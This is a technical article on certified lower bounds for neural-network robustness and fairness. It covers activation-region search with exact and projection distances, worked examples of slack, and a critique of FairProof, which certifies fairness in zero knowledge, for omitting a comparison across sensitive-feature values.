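# Certified lower bounds on robustness and fairness: when a proven underestimate can stand in for the exact value

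## What a certified lower bound says

A certified lower bound on robustness is a distance around a given input, together with a proof that the model assigns the same label to every input closer than that distance. The model is usually a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as images into digits or loan applicants into approved and rejected. A change too small for a person to notice can alter such a network's output, so engineers and auditors want to know how far an input can move before its label changes. Finding that distance exactly often takes too much computation. Proving a smaller distance takes far less, but researchers disagree about when it can replace the exact value.

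The same idea applies to fairness. The input is one person's data, and the goal is to prove that the decision stays the same for any sex or race and for any change to the other features within a stated distance. This property is called local individual fairness.

### Exact radius, certified radius and slack

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at an input as the smallest distance from that input to the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes. We call this distance the exact radius. It depends on the norm used to measure distance, so a radius means little unless its norm is known. The Euclidean norm measures straight-line distance, the maximum norm takes the largest change in any single feature, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes in all features.

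A certified radius is a number proven not to exceed the exact radius. Zero always qualifies, so in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also ask that the bound be reasonably close to the exact radius and take a reasonable time to compute. The slack is the exact radius minus the certified radius. One can also express it as a ratio, certified over exact, where 1 means no slack. On small networks, where they could compute the exact radius, Weng and colleagues found it was two to three times the certified radius, a ratio of roughly a third to a half. Their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact computation.

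Weng and colleagues discuss CLEVER, a score that estimates the exact radius rather than bounding it. It came close to the exact radius in their tests, but it has no certificate. It may exceed the exact radius on any particular input, and there is no way to tell from the score when it does.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies more than is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that refuses to certify any input is sound; Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier "vacuous". A method is complete if, given enough time, it certifies everything that is true. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), completeness increases running time because a complete verifier must split the problem into cases, exponentially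 many at worst, while an incomplete one replaces the network with a simpler approximation that it can handle in polynomial time.

With a time limit, even a complete verifier can leave some true statements uncertified. The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave a complete verifier 45 seconds of case-splitting per query and recorded the outcome as unknown when time ran out. This happened in 1% of cases on a set of handwritten digits and in 5% on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft along a taxiway.

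An attack can give an upper bound on the exact radius by searching for a nearby input with a different label. If it finds one at distance 0.5, the exact radius is at most 0.5, and that input proves it. A failed attack establishes no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. A certified radius and a successful attack together bracket the exact radius. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts with zero as the lower bound and the distance of the best attack so far as the upper bound, then uses a verifier to narrow the gap to any desired precision.

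In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At one test point, their solver proved a radius of 0.025 in the maximum norm safe and found a counterexample within 0.05, so the exact radius lies between the two. Larger radii can take much longer to prove. At another point, proving a radius of 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

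### A case with no slack

For a linear classifier none of this trouble arises. Such a classifier multiplies the features by fixed weights w, adds a constant b, and decides by the sign of the score w·x + b. The exact radius in the Euclidean norm is

|w·x + b| / ||w||

If w = (3, 4), b = −10 and the input is x = (0, 0), the score is −10 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the exact radius is 10/5 = 2.

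Moving the input by a step δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most the length of w times the length of δ. Since w has length 5, raising the score from −10 to 0 takes a step of length at least 2, which gives a lower bound. A step from the origin along w to (1.2, 1.6) has length 2 and brings the score to 3.6 + 6.4 − 10 = 0, so 2 is also an upper bound. The smallest step that raises the score to 0 therefore has length exactly 2.

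Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove the formula for the other norms, where only the divisor changes. With the same classifier and input, the divisor for the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the radius is about 1.43. For the ℓ1 norm, the divisor is the largest absolute weight, 4, so the radius is 2.5.

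### Activation regions

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU passes a positive value on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. The network is linear over the set of inputs that share a pattern of on and off units, which is called an activation region. Croce and colleagues describe the region as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, and running the network once on an input in the region gives all their coefficients. The regions tile the input space. Jordan and colleagues show that, except in rare coincidences among the weights, crossing from one region to the next switches exactly one unit. The flat piece of border between two regions is a facet, and it is a boundary facet if the model's decision changes there.

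Inside one region the linear formula applies, and it is tempting to stop there. A network with one input and two units shows the danger. Let the score be

f(x) = 5 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

and let the decision depend on whether the score is positive. At x = 1 the first unit is on and the second off, so the score nearby is 5 − x. The linear formula puts the change of decision at x = 5, a distance of 4. But the second unit switches on at x = 2, after which the score falls four times as fast and reaches zero at x = 2.75. On the left the score never drops below its current value. The exact radius is 1.75, less than half of what the local formula gave.

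The distance to the edge of the region, by contrast, is safe to use as a certified radius. It is 1 here, since the nearest units switch at x = 0 and x = 2. Within that distance the local formula holds and stays positive, so the decision cannot change. This radius has a slack of 0.75 and a ratio of about 0.57. Distances of this type take little compute, and the projection distance, measured to the whole hyperplane that contains a facet, takes even less.

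Finding the exact radius requires following the tiles outward to the nearest boundary facet, and there may be a great many tiles. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard upper limit. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of tiles grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). With a single hidden layer of 100 units, that expression equals 10,000 for two inputs and 10^20 for ten. Katz and colleagues note that a naive solver may face 2^n sub-problems for a network with n ReLUs in total, and their aircraft networks had 300.

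### Why the exact radius is hard to find

A cleverer search might avoid visiting all those regions, but there is strong evidence that no search does so in every case. Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the basic problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether, given linear limits on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, any permitted input produces a permitted output. Nobody knows an algorithm for NP-complete problems whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof turns 3-SAT, a logical puzzle known to be hard, into a network. Each clause of the puzzle becomes a small group of units that outputs 1 if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds, and a final unit adds up these outputs. Finding an input that makes the sum equal the number of clauses then solves the puzzle.

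Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw in each half of that proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that a solution is easy to check, without showing that one can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. And the units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves, so the result stands, and strengthened it by showing that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, with each input confined to the interval from 0 to 1. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but this helps little with real networks.

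Limits of that shape connect the theorem to robustness because a ball in the maximum norm is a box with equal sides. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states the result directly for the worst perturbation within a box and credits it essentially to Katz and colleagues.

A single input in the ball that flips the label is a short proof that the network is not robust there, but a certificate has to cover every input in the ball, and no known form of proof for that stays short for all networks. Certifying robustness is co-NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places counterfactual fairness, roughly the requirement that a decision would not change if a sensitive feature did, in the same class.

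Even approximating the exact radius with a guaranteed quality is hard in the ℓ1 norm. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the exact one, where n is the number of neurons. For large networks, this rules out a guarantee that the certified radius is never less than half the exact one. (The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2.) Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version of the proof, each input of the network stands for a set, and the output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The distance to a changed label is then the size of the smallest cover, which other researchers had already shown to be hard to approximate.

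Froese and colleagues proved that approximating the largest value a network can output is NP-hard, whatever multiplicative error one allows. They also showed that plain enumeration of regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT.

The hardness of these networks does not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that it survives small random noise added to every weight, even with one hidden layer, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and experience suggests that many are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues, for example, never needed nested case-splits on anything close to all 300 units.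 The limit for sound verification in 2017 was a few hundred nodes, according to *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, while *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the point where scaling becomes difficult at a few million neurons. The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they do not show how large the slack is on a given one.

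### Which side is safe

A lower bound is safe for a radius because a larger radius is better. If the bound is loose, the model is more robust than certified. For quantities where less is better, such as group disparity (the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable decision), the safe bound is an upper one. A proof that the disparity is at least 2 percentage points doesn't rule out 20. Error rates also need an upper bound. Croce and colleagues bound the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong or that an attacker could flip, using certification for the upper bound and attacks for the lower.

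A supposed lower bound that exceeds the true value gives false reassurance, and the error can go unnoticed in an intermediate step. Many certifiers divide the model's margin, the lead of the winning class, by its sensitivity, the most the margin can change per unit of distance. In the linear example, the margin is 10 and the sensitivity is 5, so the real boundary is at 2. Overstating the sensitivity as 8 gives a certified radius of 1.25, which is conservative but valid, but understating it as 4 gives a radius of 2.5, which is past the boundary. Murray therefore computes each layer's sensitivity with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, rather than the more familiar power iteration, which approaches it from below.

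A certified radius of 0.3 means that the exact radius is at least 0.3. The exact radius could be 0.31, or it could be 30.

Some argue that a bound that takes little computation is enough, especially when a company has to prove the fairness of a model it keeps secret. Others argue that audits need exact values, or at least much tighter bounds. Still others prefer to give up the worst-case guarantee and report a probability with a stated level of confidence. The disagreement is about which audit decisions a bound can settle, whether the proof covers the network as it actually runs on a computer, and whether the certified quantity is the one the audit needs.

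## How projection distances give a lower bound

A facet is a flat piece with edges, and the hyperplane that contains it extends past those edges forever. In two dimensions, the facet is a line segment and the hyperplane is the whole line. The projection distance is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the hyperplane, which may lie outside the facet. Since every point of the facet is also on the hyperplane, the projection distance is never more than the distance to the facet. It can be far less if the input is close to the hyperplane but far from the facet.

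### What each distance costs

Write the hyperplane as the set of points z with a·z = b. In the Euclidean norm, its distance from an input x is

|b − a·x| / ||a||

This is the formula for the linear classifier again, with the same proof: a step δ changes a·x by at most ||a|| times ||δ||.

For the other norms, Croce and colleagues use Hölder's inequality, |a·δ| ≤ ||a||_q ||δ||_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The distance becomes |b − a·x| / ||a||_q. In the maximum norm, the shortest step changes every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that moves a·x toward b. In the ℓ1 norm, it changes only the feature with the largest coefficient. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4), the shortest step is about (1.43, 1.43) in the maximum norm and (0, 2.5) in the ℓ1 norm.

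Computing the projection distance to a facet's hyperplane takes one dot product and one norm, so the work grows in proportion to the number of features. To compute the distance to the facet itself, a solver must find the nearest point that lies on the hyperplane and satisfies the inequalities that mark the facet's edges, up to one for each unit in the network. Jordan and colleagues write this as a linear program for the ℓ1 and maximum norms and as a quadratic program with linear constraints for the Euclidean norm. Good solvers exist for both, but a region can have as many facets as the network has units, and each facet needs its own program.

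Jordan and colleagues want exact distances, so they use hyperplanes only to avoid solving unnecessary quadratic programs. If a hyperplane misses the part of the input space still under search, its facet does too, and the solver can skip it. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) drops the solver and uses projection distances throughout. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a system for proving the fairness of a secret model, does the same because a cryptographic proof of a few arithmetic operations takes much less computation than a proof of a quadratic solver's run.

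### One region: when the projection is exact

For a single region, the shortcut gives the exact distance to the border, because this equals the distance to the nearest of the region's hyperplanes. This holds even though some of the other projection distances may be too small.

To see why, let p be the point nearest to the input on the nearest hyperplane, at distance t. If p lay outside the region, it would be on the wrong side of some other hyperplane, and the segment from the input to p would cross that hyperplane before reaching p. That hyperplane would then be less than t away, which contradicts t being the distance to the nearest one. So p lies on the region's border, and t is the true distance to the border.

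Croce and colleagues use this fact to prove a theorem involving two distances. The first, d_B, is the smallest projection distance to a hyperplane on which some unit switches. The second, d_D, is the smallest projection distance to a hyperplane on which the region's linear formula gives another class the same score as the current one. With ten classes, there are nine hyperplanes of this second kind.

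- If d_B ≤ d_D, then d_B is a certified radius.
- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact radius.

The previous section's one-input network, with d_B = 1 and d_D = 4, is an example of the first case. In the second case, the nearest point on the nearest decision plane lies within d_B of the input, where the linear formula still holds, so the decision changes at that point.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, give the smaller of the same two distances as a lower bound and call it the simplex certificate. They do not note that this bound is exact whenever d_D is the smaller distance. They suggest linear programs to find the exact distance when the nearest counterexample is inside the region, but no program is necessary when d_D is the smaller distance.

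How often the theorem gives the exact radius depends on the training and the data. Croce and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on images of German traffic signs. With ordinary training, the theorem gave the exact Euclidean radius for 1.12% of test images. When they trained the network to keep both kinds of hyperplane away from the training points, the share rose to 99.97%. With the same method, the share was only 11.22% on images of clothing and 0.20% on handwritten digits. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, it stayed below 0.1% on all three datasets.

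So for most inputs, the exact radius depends on regions beyond the first. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes this in terms of algebraic geometry. The boundary is flat on each region, so there is only one candidate for the nearest point on its hyperplane and no algebraic difficulty. Verification is hard because of the number of relevant regions and the way their pieces of boundary fit together.

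### The search across regions

GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, explores activation regions outward from the input. When a decision boundary cuts through a region, as it often does, the search keeps only the part with the input's label and treats the cut as another facet, called a boundary facet. The search uses a priority queue, a list from which it always takes, or "pops", the item with the smallest distance.

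1. Run the network on the input to find the starting region. Compute the distance to each of its facets and put the facets in the queue.
2. Pop the nearest facet.
3. If it is a boundary facet, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise enter the region on the other side, unless the search has already explored it. Put that region's facets in the queue with their distances, and go back to step 2.

The program has little to update when it enters a neighbouring region. Exactly one unit switches at the facet, so the program flips that unit and recomputes the coefficients of the hyperplanes. The first layer's coefficients never change, because no earlier unit affects them, so Fromherz and colleagues compute them once for all inputs.

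When the facet distances are exact, the distances popped from the queue never decrease, because the straight line from the input to any newly found facet must leave the explored regions through a facet already in the queue, and that facet is at least as near. The first boundary facet popped is therefore the nearest one, and its distance is the exact radius. Every distance popped before that is also a certified radius, so stopping the search early still gives a valid lower bound.

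Croce and colleagues had sketched a small version of this search that stopped after at most five neighbouring regions. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, restate GeoCert with a running upper bound. Each piece of decision boundary the search finds gives an upper bound on the exact radius, and the search ends when the next distance in the queue reaches the lowest of these bounds. Setting the upper bound to a chosen radius at the start turns the measurement into a yes-or-no test at that radius. Their own method groups the regions by layer. The first layer's hyperplanes divide the space into large blocks, and later layers divide each block further. If a quick bound shows that a block contains no decision boundary, the search can discard it.

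*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) applies the same walk from region to region through shared facets to networks that serve as proofs that a physical system never enters an unsafe state. The walk must list every region that meets a certain boundary, and it is sure to find them all only if that boundary is connected. A search for the nearest change of decision does not need this assumption, because a straight line connects the input to that change.

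### Why projection distances keep the search sound

When projection distances replace all the facet distances in the queue, the popped distances are no longer guaranteed to increase, so the argument for GeoCert fails. The result is still a certified radius, but proving this requires a different argument.

Let r be the exact radius and let z be a nearest point where the decision changes. Draw the line segment from the input to z. We claim that until the search stops, the queue always contains a facet whose projection distance is at most r.

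The segment from the input to z starts in the first region explored and leaves the explored regions at z or earlier, through a facet of one of them. The search put that facet in the queue when it explored the region, and the facet must still be there. If the search had popped it, either it was a boundary facet and the search would have stopped, or the region on the other side would now be explored and the segment would not be leaving the explored regions there. The crossing point is on the segment, so it is at most r from the input. It is also on the facet's hyperplane, so the projection distance is at most r.

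Since the search always pops the smallest distance in the queue, every distance it pops is at most r. That includes the last one, so the certified bound never exceeds the true value.

The segment may pass through a corner, where several units switch at once. Moving its far end slightly, to another point with a different label, avoids the corner. This move can be arbitrarily small, so the conclusion still holds. The queue may also contain hyperplanes that do not touch their region anywhere, because the projection distance does not show whether they do. These extra entries can make the popped distances smaller but never larger, so they can reduce precision without invalidating the proof.

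Fromherz and colleagues prove their algorithm sound with the same kind of segment argument. Yadav and colleagues rely on the correctness theorem for GeoCert, which concerns distances to the facets themselves. The popping order is reliable for those distances, but the theorem does not automatically extend to projection distances. Their written proof therefore has a gap, although the segment argument shows that the result is correct.

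### A worked example

The following network, constructed for this purpose, has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x, y) = 10.8 − max(0, y + 10) + 1.6·max(0, x − 0.5)

The model assigns the positive class if f is above 0. The input is (0, 0), where f = 10.8 − 10 = 0.8.

Near the input, the first unit is on and the second is off, so f = 0.8 − y and the decision changes on the line y = 0.8. To the right of x = 0.5, the second unit is also on, so f = 0.8 − y + 1.6x − 0.8 = 1.6x − y and the decision changes on the line y = 1.6x. Below y = −10, the first unit is off and f is at least 10.8, so the decision never changes. The boundary is therefore flat at y = 0.8 up to x = 0.5, then rises to the right. Its nearest point to the input is (0, 0.8), so the exact radius is 0.8.

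| Facet | What happens there | Distance to the facet | Projection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | second unit switches on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y = 0.8, left of x = 0.5 | decision changes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| y = −10, left of x = 0.5 | first unit switches off | 10 | 10 |
| y = 1.6x, right of x = 0.5 | decision changes | 0.94 | 0 |
| y = −10, right of x = 0.5 | first unit switches off | 10.01 | 10 |

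The first three facets belong to the starting region and enter the queue immediately. The search then pops the facet x = 0.5, at distance 0.5, enters the region on the right, and adds the last two facets to the queue.

With exact distances, the next facet out of the queue is y = 0.8. It is a boundary facet, and the search correctly returns 0.8.

With projection distances, the next facet is y = 1.6x. The part of this line on the boundary starts at (0.5, 0.8), almost 1 unit from the input, but the full line passes through the origin, so its projection distance is 0. The search stops there because this is a boundary facet. Yadav and colleagues' algorithm returns the last distance popped, so it certifies only the trivial radius of 0.

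Fromherz and colleagues avoid this in the lower-bound version of their algorithm by tracking the largest distance popped so far and returning it, which here gives 0.5. The proof above still applies, because if every popped distance is at most the exact radius, so is the largest of them.

Jordan and colleagues describe another way to order the queue. For each point on a facet, they divide the margin by an upper bound on the margin's sensitivity and add the result to the point's distance. They then rank the facet by the smallest such sum. The input must still travel at least the added distance before the decision can change. In the example, the sensitivity is at most √(1.6² + 1), or about 1.89. The facet x = 0.5 then ranks at about 0.85, behind the boundary facet y = 0.8, so the search finds the exact radius without entering the second region. But ranking a facet this way again requires solving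 an optimisation problem over it.

### How large the slack can get

In the example, the last-distance rule certifies 0 while the exact radius is 0.8, a slack of 0.8. The soundness proof allows this because it only shows that the popped distances are not too large. If all lengths in the example are multiplied by a thousand, the exact radius becomes 800 and the rule still certifies 0.

The largest-distance rule has no general limit on its slack either. If the second unit switches on at x = 0.01 instead of x = 0.5, and the coefficient is 80 instead of 1.6, the line in the second region becomes y = 80x. This line also passes through the origin, and the exact radius is still 0.8. The search pops 0.01, then 0, and certifies 0.01. That is one eightieth of the exact radius, and smaller switching points with steeper slopes would make the ratio arbitrarily small.

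The largest-distance rule is still better in every case. Both rules visit the same regions in the same order, and keeping the maximum takes one comparison per popped facet. The first distance popped is the smaller of d_B and d_D, so a search that keeps the largest distance never returns less than the one-region theorem. A search that returns the last distance can return less. In the example, the starting region alone proves a radius of 0.5, but entering a second region lowers the certificate to 0. An auditor who sees a radius near 0 from such a search cannot tell whether the decision is fragile or the last hyperplane just happened to pass close to the input.

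Many inputs have limits, such as pixel values that must lie between 0 and 1, and the nearest point on a hyperplane may violate them. Croce and colleagues therefore measure the distance to the nearest permitted point, which tightens the bound but requires a one-dimensional optimisation. They compute the ordinary distances first and sort them, so that only a few hyperplanes need the longer calculation. Accounting for the limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

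Another option, which Fromherz and colleagues mention, is to fall back on constraint solving only when a projection is inconclusive. In the example, this would take a single quadratic program, which gives 0.94 as the true distance to the inconclusive piece of y = 1.6x. The search puts the piece back in the queue at that distance. The next facet popped is y = 0.8, and the result is exact. GeoCert would have solved up to five programs for the same result. A search that treats every inconclusive boundary facet this way always ends with the exact radius, because no popped distance exceeds r and the true distance to a boundary facet is never below r. However, it may have to pass through many more regions than GeoCert, because the distances to facets between regions are still underestimates.

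### When the bound is tight and when the answer is "unknown"

A projection search can sometimes prove that its bound is exact. When it pops a boundary facet, it runs the network on the projected point, which is the point on the facet's hyperplane nearest to the input. If the decision changes there, the point is a counterexample, so the exact radius is at most its distance from the input. The largest popped distance is at least the counterexample's distance and at most the exact radius, so all three are equal.

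This would happen in the example if the second unit switched on at x = 0.9 instead of 0.5. The first facet popped would be y = 0.8, the projected point (0, 0.8) would lie on the real boundary, and the search would return 0.8 with a proof that no larger radius is possible. With the switch at 0.5, the last projected point is the input itself. It has the input's label, so it is not a counterexample, and the search cannot determine how far the lower bound is below the exact radius.

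On larger networks, the bound is rarely proven tight. Fromherz and colleagues ran their search for up to 60 seconds on each of 100 images of clothing. It found a real counterexample, which gave an exact radius, for three images on a network with four layers of 500 units and for one image on a network with three layers of 1,000 units. Most of the other searches ran out of time before reaching any decision boundary.

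The basic version of Fast Geometric Projections tests one fixed radius. It explores every region whose hyperplanes come within that radius of the input. If it finds no decision plane that close, it returns "robust". If it finds one, it checks the input's projection onto that plane. It returns "not robust" if the projected point is a real counterexample, and "unknown" if the point keeps the input's label.

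The example produces all three answers. At radius 0.4, no hyperplane is close enough to affect the result, so the answer is "robust". At 0.9, the starting region contains the counterexample (0, 0.8), so the answer is "not robust". At 0.6, the search crosses x = 0.5 and meets the line y = 1.6x at projection distance 0. The answer is then "unknown", although the model is robust at that radius.

The algorithm cannot ignore a decision plane just because its projected point is harmless. The part of y = 1.6x that is a real decision boundary begins at distance 0.94. A ball of radius 0.95 reaches it and a ball of radius 0.6 does not, but the projected point is (0, 0) in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the algorithm would need the edges of the facet, which the projection does not include.

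Fromherz and colleagues reduced the number of "unknown" results by continuing the search after an inconclusive boundary, in case it found a real counterexample elsewhere. On four networks for handwritten digits, the number of unknowns per 100 inputs fell from 7, 8, 16 and 9 to 4, 5, 3 and 3, respectively. Continuing can change "unknown" to "not robust" but never to "robust", because the inconclusive boundary is still unresolved when the queue is empty.

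A further difficulty in the maximum norm is that a hyperplane may have more than one nearest point. For example, every point on the line y = 0.8 between x = −0.8 and x = 0.8 is at distance 0.8 from the origin in that norm. The point (0, 0.8) is a counterexample, but at (0.8, 0.8) the second unit is on, f is 0.48 and the label has not changed. Fromherz and colleagues pick one nearest point arbitrarily, so they can pick one that is not a counterexample. On their smallest digit network, at radius 0.01 in the maximum norm, two complete verifiers each found 5 inputs out of 100 that were not robust. The projection method found none of them and returned "unknown" on 6 inputs.

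## The case for cheap bounds: fairness audits of models that stay secret

A bank may have to show that its lending model is fair without revealing the model. The weights are valuable, and someone who obtained them could learn about the customers whose data trained the model. The machine-learning group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD ML, 2024) proposes giving the applicant a certified radius of fairness with the loan decision, along with a cryptographic proof that the bank computed the radius correctly. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the weights.

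More commonly, an outside auditor tests the model on a reference dataset. Yadav and colleagues object that the public must then trust the auditor, that the result depends on the dataset, and that the bank can show the auditor one model and use another on its customers. A zero-knowledge proof avoids these problems, but it is slow. Its basic operations are additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and a programmer must build everything else, such as a comparison or a square root, from these.

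In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) report that computing a robustness bound for a network with ten hidden units took 14 microseconds and proving it took 35 seconds, about 2.5 million times as long. For networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, proving took between 100 and 1,000 times as long as computing. At 1,000 times, an exact computation that takes one hour would take about six weeks to prove.

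A lower bound also suits the applicant, because it can't overstate the model's fairness. The bank chooses the method, so an applicant has reason to suspect any estimate that could come out too high. The applicant doesn't need to know how loose the bound is, and the bank has a motive to tighten it, since a tighter bound raises the fairness score it can report.

### How FairProof works

FairProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, measures distance with the Euclidean norm over only the non-sensitive features. These features are standardised, so a radius of 0.5 allows a combined change of half a standard deviation.

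The algorithm fixes the sensitive features at one combination of values and looks for the smallest change to the other features that changes the decision. This restricts the search to a slice through the activation regions. The algorithm runs one projection search in each slice and reports the smallest radius it finds. If sex has two values and ethnicity has five, it needs ten searches.

Before using the model, the bank publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them. The bank cannot later claim that the string was made from different weights. Every later proof refers to the same string, so the bank cannot switch models between customers. The bank also computes one representative point inside each region and on each facet. The number of points can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, but the bank computes them only once.

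For each applicant, the bank runs the search privately and then proves that each step was correct:

1. **Starting region.** The proof runs the committed network on the applicant's data and derives the region from the units that are on.
2. **Distances.** It recomputes the projection distance to each facet's hyperplane.
3. **Neighbours.** It derives each new region from its representative point. It then checks that exactly one unit has switched and that the old and new regions share the popped facet.
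4. **Boundary.** It checks whether the network's two outputs tie at the popped facet's representative point, which would make it a boundary facet.
5. **Order.** It compares the popped distance with every distance still waiting. Proof software has no priority queue, but these comparisons do the same job.

Two further checks show that the reported radius is no larger than the radius from any slice and that the announced decision is the network's real output. The applicant learns the network's architecture and the number of facets the search visited, but nothing else about the weights.

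### What the certificates cost

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets. Adult concerns income and Default Credit concerns loan defaults, both with gender as the sensitive feature. German Credit concerns loan applications, with foreign-worker status as the sensitive feature. All the networks had two small hidden layers. The times below are averages over 100 random test points, on one processor without parallel computing.

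| Dataset | Units in the hidden layers | Facets popped | Proof time per applicant (minutes) | Setup proofs (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 13 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 40 | 4.90 | 3.61 |
| Default Credit | 2 and 4 | 25 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Default Credit | 4 and 2 | 28 | 3.52 | 2.31 |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 41 | 3.94 | 1.72 |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 38 | 3.94 | 1.34 |

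The 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB proof that Yadav and colleagues report in their introduction are for the fastest of the six networks. Each popped facet takes roughly five to eight seconds. Checking a proof takes the applicant at most about three seconds, according to UCSD ML. Yadav and colleagues warn that very large models may have too many facets to handle, and suggest certifying only the final layers in that case.

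Yadav and colleagues say the boundary check takes the most computation, while UCSD ML says the neighbour check does. Either way, the distance calculation is not the most demanding step, so there may be room to use a better distance measure.

Yadav and colleagues chose projection distances to avoid proving a quadratic solver's run, but the bank could run the solver in private and prove only that its answer is right. In the previous section's example, the projection distance to the line y = 1.6x is 0, while the facet on that line is 0.94 away. Every point on the facet satisfies two conditions, y = 1.6x and x ≥ 0.5. Multiplying the first by 0.8 and the second by 1.78 and adding them gives

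0.5x + 0.8y ≥ 0.89

The distance from the input (0, 0) to the nearest point that satisfies this inequality is 0.89/√0.89, or about 0.94. This is the exact distance to the facet, and the proof needs only a weighted sum and one more projection.

This works for any facet at a positive distance, by the duality theory of quadratic programs. Some choice of multipliers gives the exact distance, and a poor choice gives a smaller but still valid lower bound. The proof must also show that the multipliers on the inequalities are not negative, which takes at most about ten comparisons per facet in networks of this size. Yadav and colleagues do not consider this option. They are justified in avoiding a proof of the solver's run because of the computation it would take, but that does not mean the proof has to settle for projection distances.

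They also do not measure how much precision the projection loses. Their appendix on the experiments adds histograms of the certificates, proof times and proof sizes, but does not compare the certificates with exact radii. This would have been easy to do with GeoCert, because their networks have only six to ten hidden units and so at most 1,024 activation patterns.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the certificates distinguish fairer models from less fair ones. Citing earlier work that links overfitting to unfairness, they trained some networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and others without it. The networks with weight decay had larger certified radii on all three datasets. This is weak evidence about fairness, because weight decay makes a network less sensitive to every feature. A network could get a larger radius this way without treating men and women any more alike.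 They had no separate measure of fairness to compare the radii with. A larger bound also doesn't guarantee a larger exact radius.

### The missing label comparison

More seriously, the reduction from fairness to robustness never compares women with men. Local individual fairness requires the applicant's decision to match that of every similar person, whatever their sex. Yadav and colleagues restate this as a separate condition for each value of the sensitive feature. They give the applicant and the similar person that value, find the radius, and take the minimum over all values, so every comparison is between people of the same sex.

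Suppose a model uses one ordinary feature x and sex, coded as s = 0 or s = 1, and approves a loan when

x + 20s − 10 > 0

An applicant with x = 0 scores 10 if s = 1 and −10 if s = 0. Changing the applicant's sex reverses the decision, so the model is not fair to this applicant at any distance, including zero. The algorithm finds the boundary at x = −10 in the slice s = 1 and at x = 10 in the slice s = 0. Both are at distance 10, so it certifies a fairness radius of ten standard deviations.

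If the numbers 20 and 10 become 200 and 100, the certificate rises to 100. Giving more weight to sex makes the model look fairer. If the model decides by sex alone, neither slice contains a boundary, and the radius has no limit.

None of the printed algorithms catches this. The main algorithm collects one radius per slice and takes the minimum. The steps that prove it ran correctly check regions, distances, neighbours, boundaries, order and the minimum. The final step checks a decision, but only for the applicant's actual sex. The correctness proof covers the search within a slice and assumes the reduction is correct.

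Yadav and colleagues kept the same five verification steps when they published the work at ICML in 2024. Their program may contain a comparison that the printed algorithms lack. They never released the code for the setup phase, according to Zhong and colleagues, who had to write their own. If the experiments followed the printed algorithms, some of the certificates may have been issued for applicants whose decision depends on their gender.

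To fix this, the bank runs the network on the applicant's data once for each value of the sensitive features before searching, and proves that all the decisions agree. If they don't, it reports that the model is unfair to this applicant and issues no radius. This adds little computation, because the first proof step already runs the network on the applicant's data to find the starting region of each slice.

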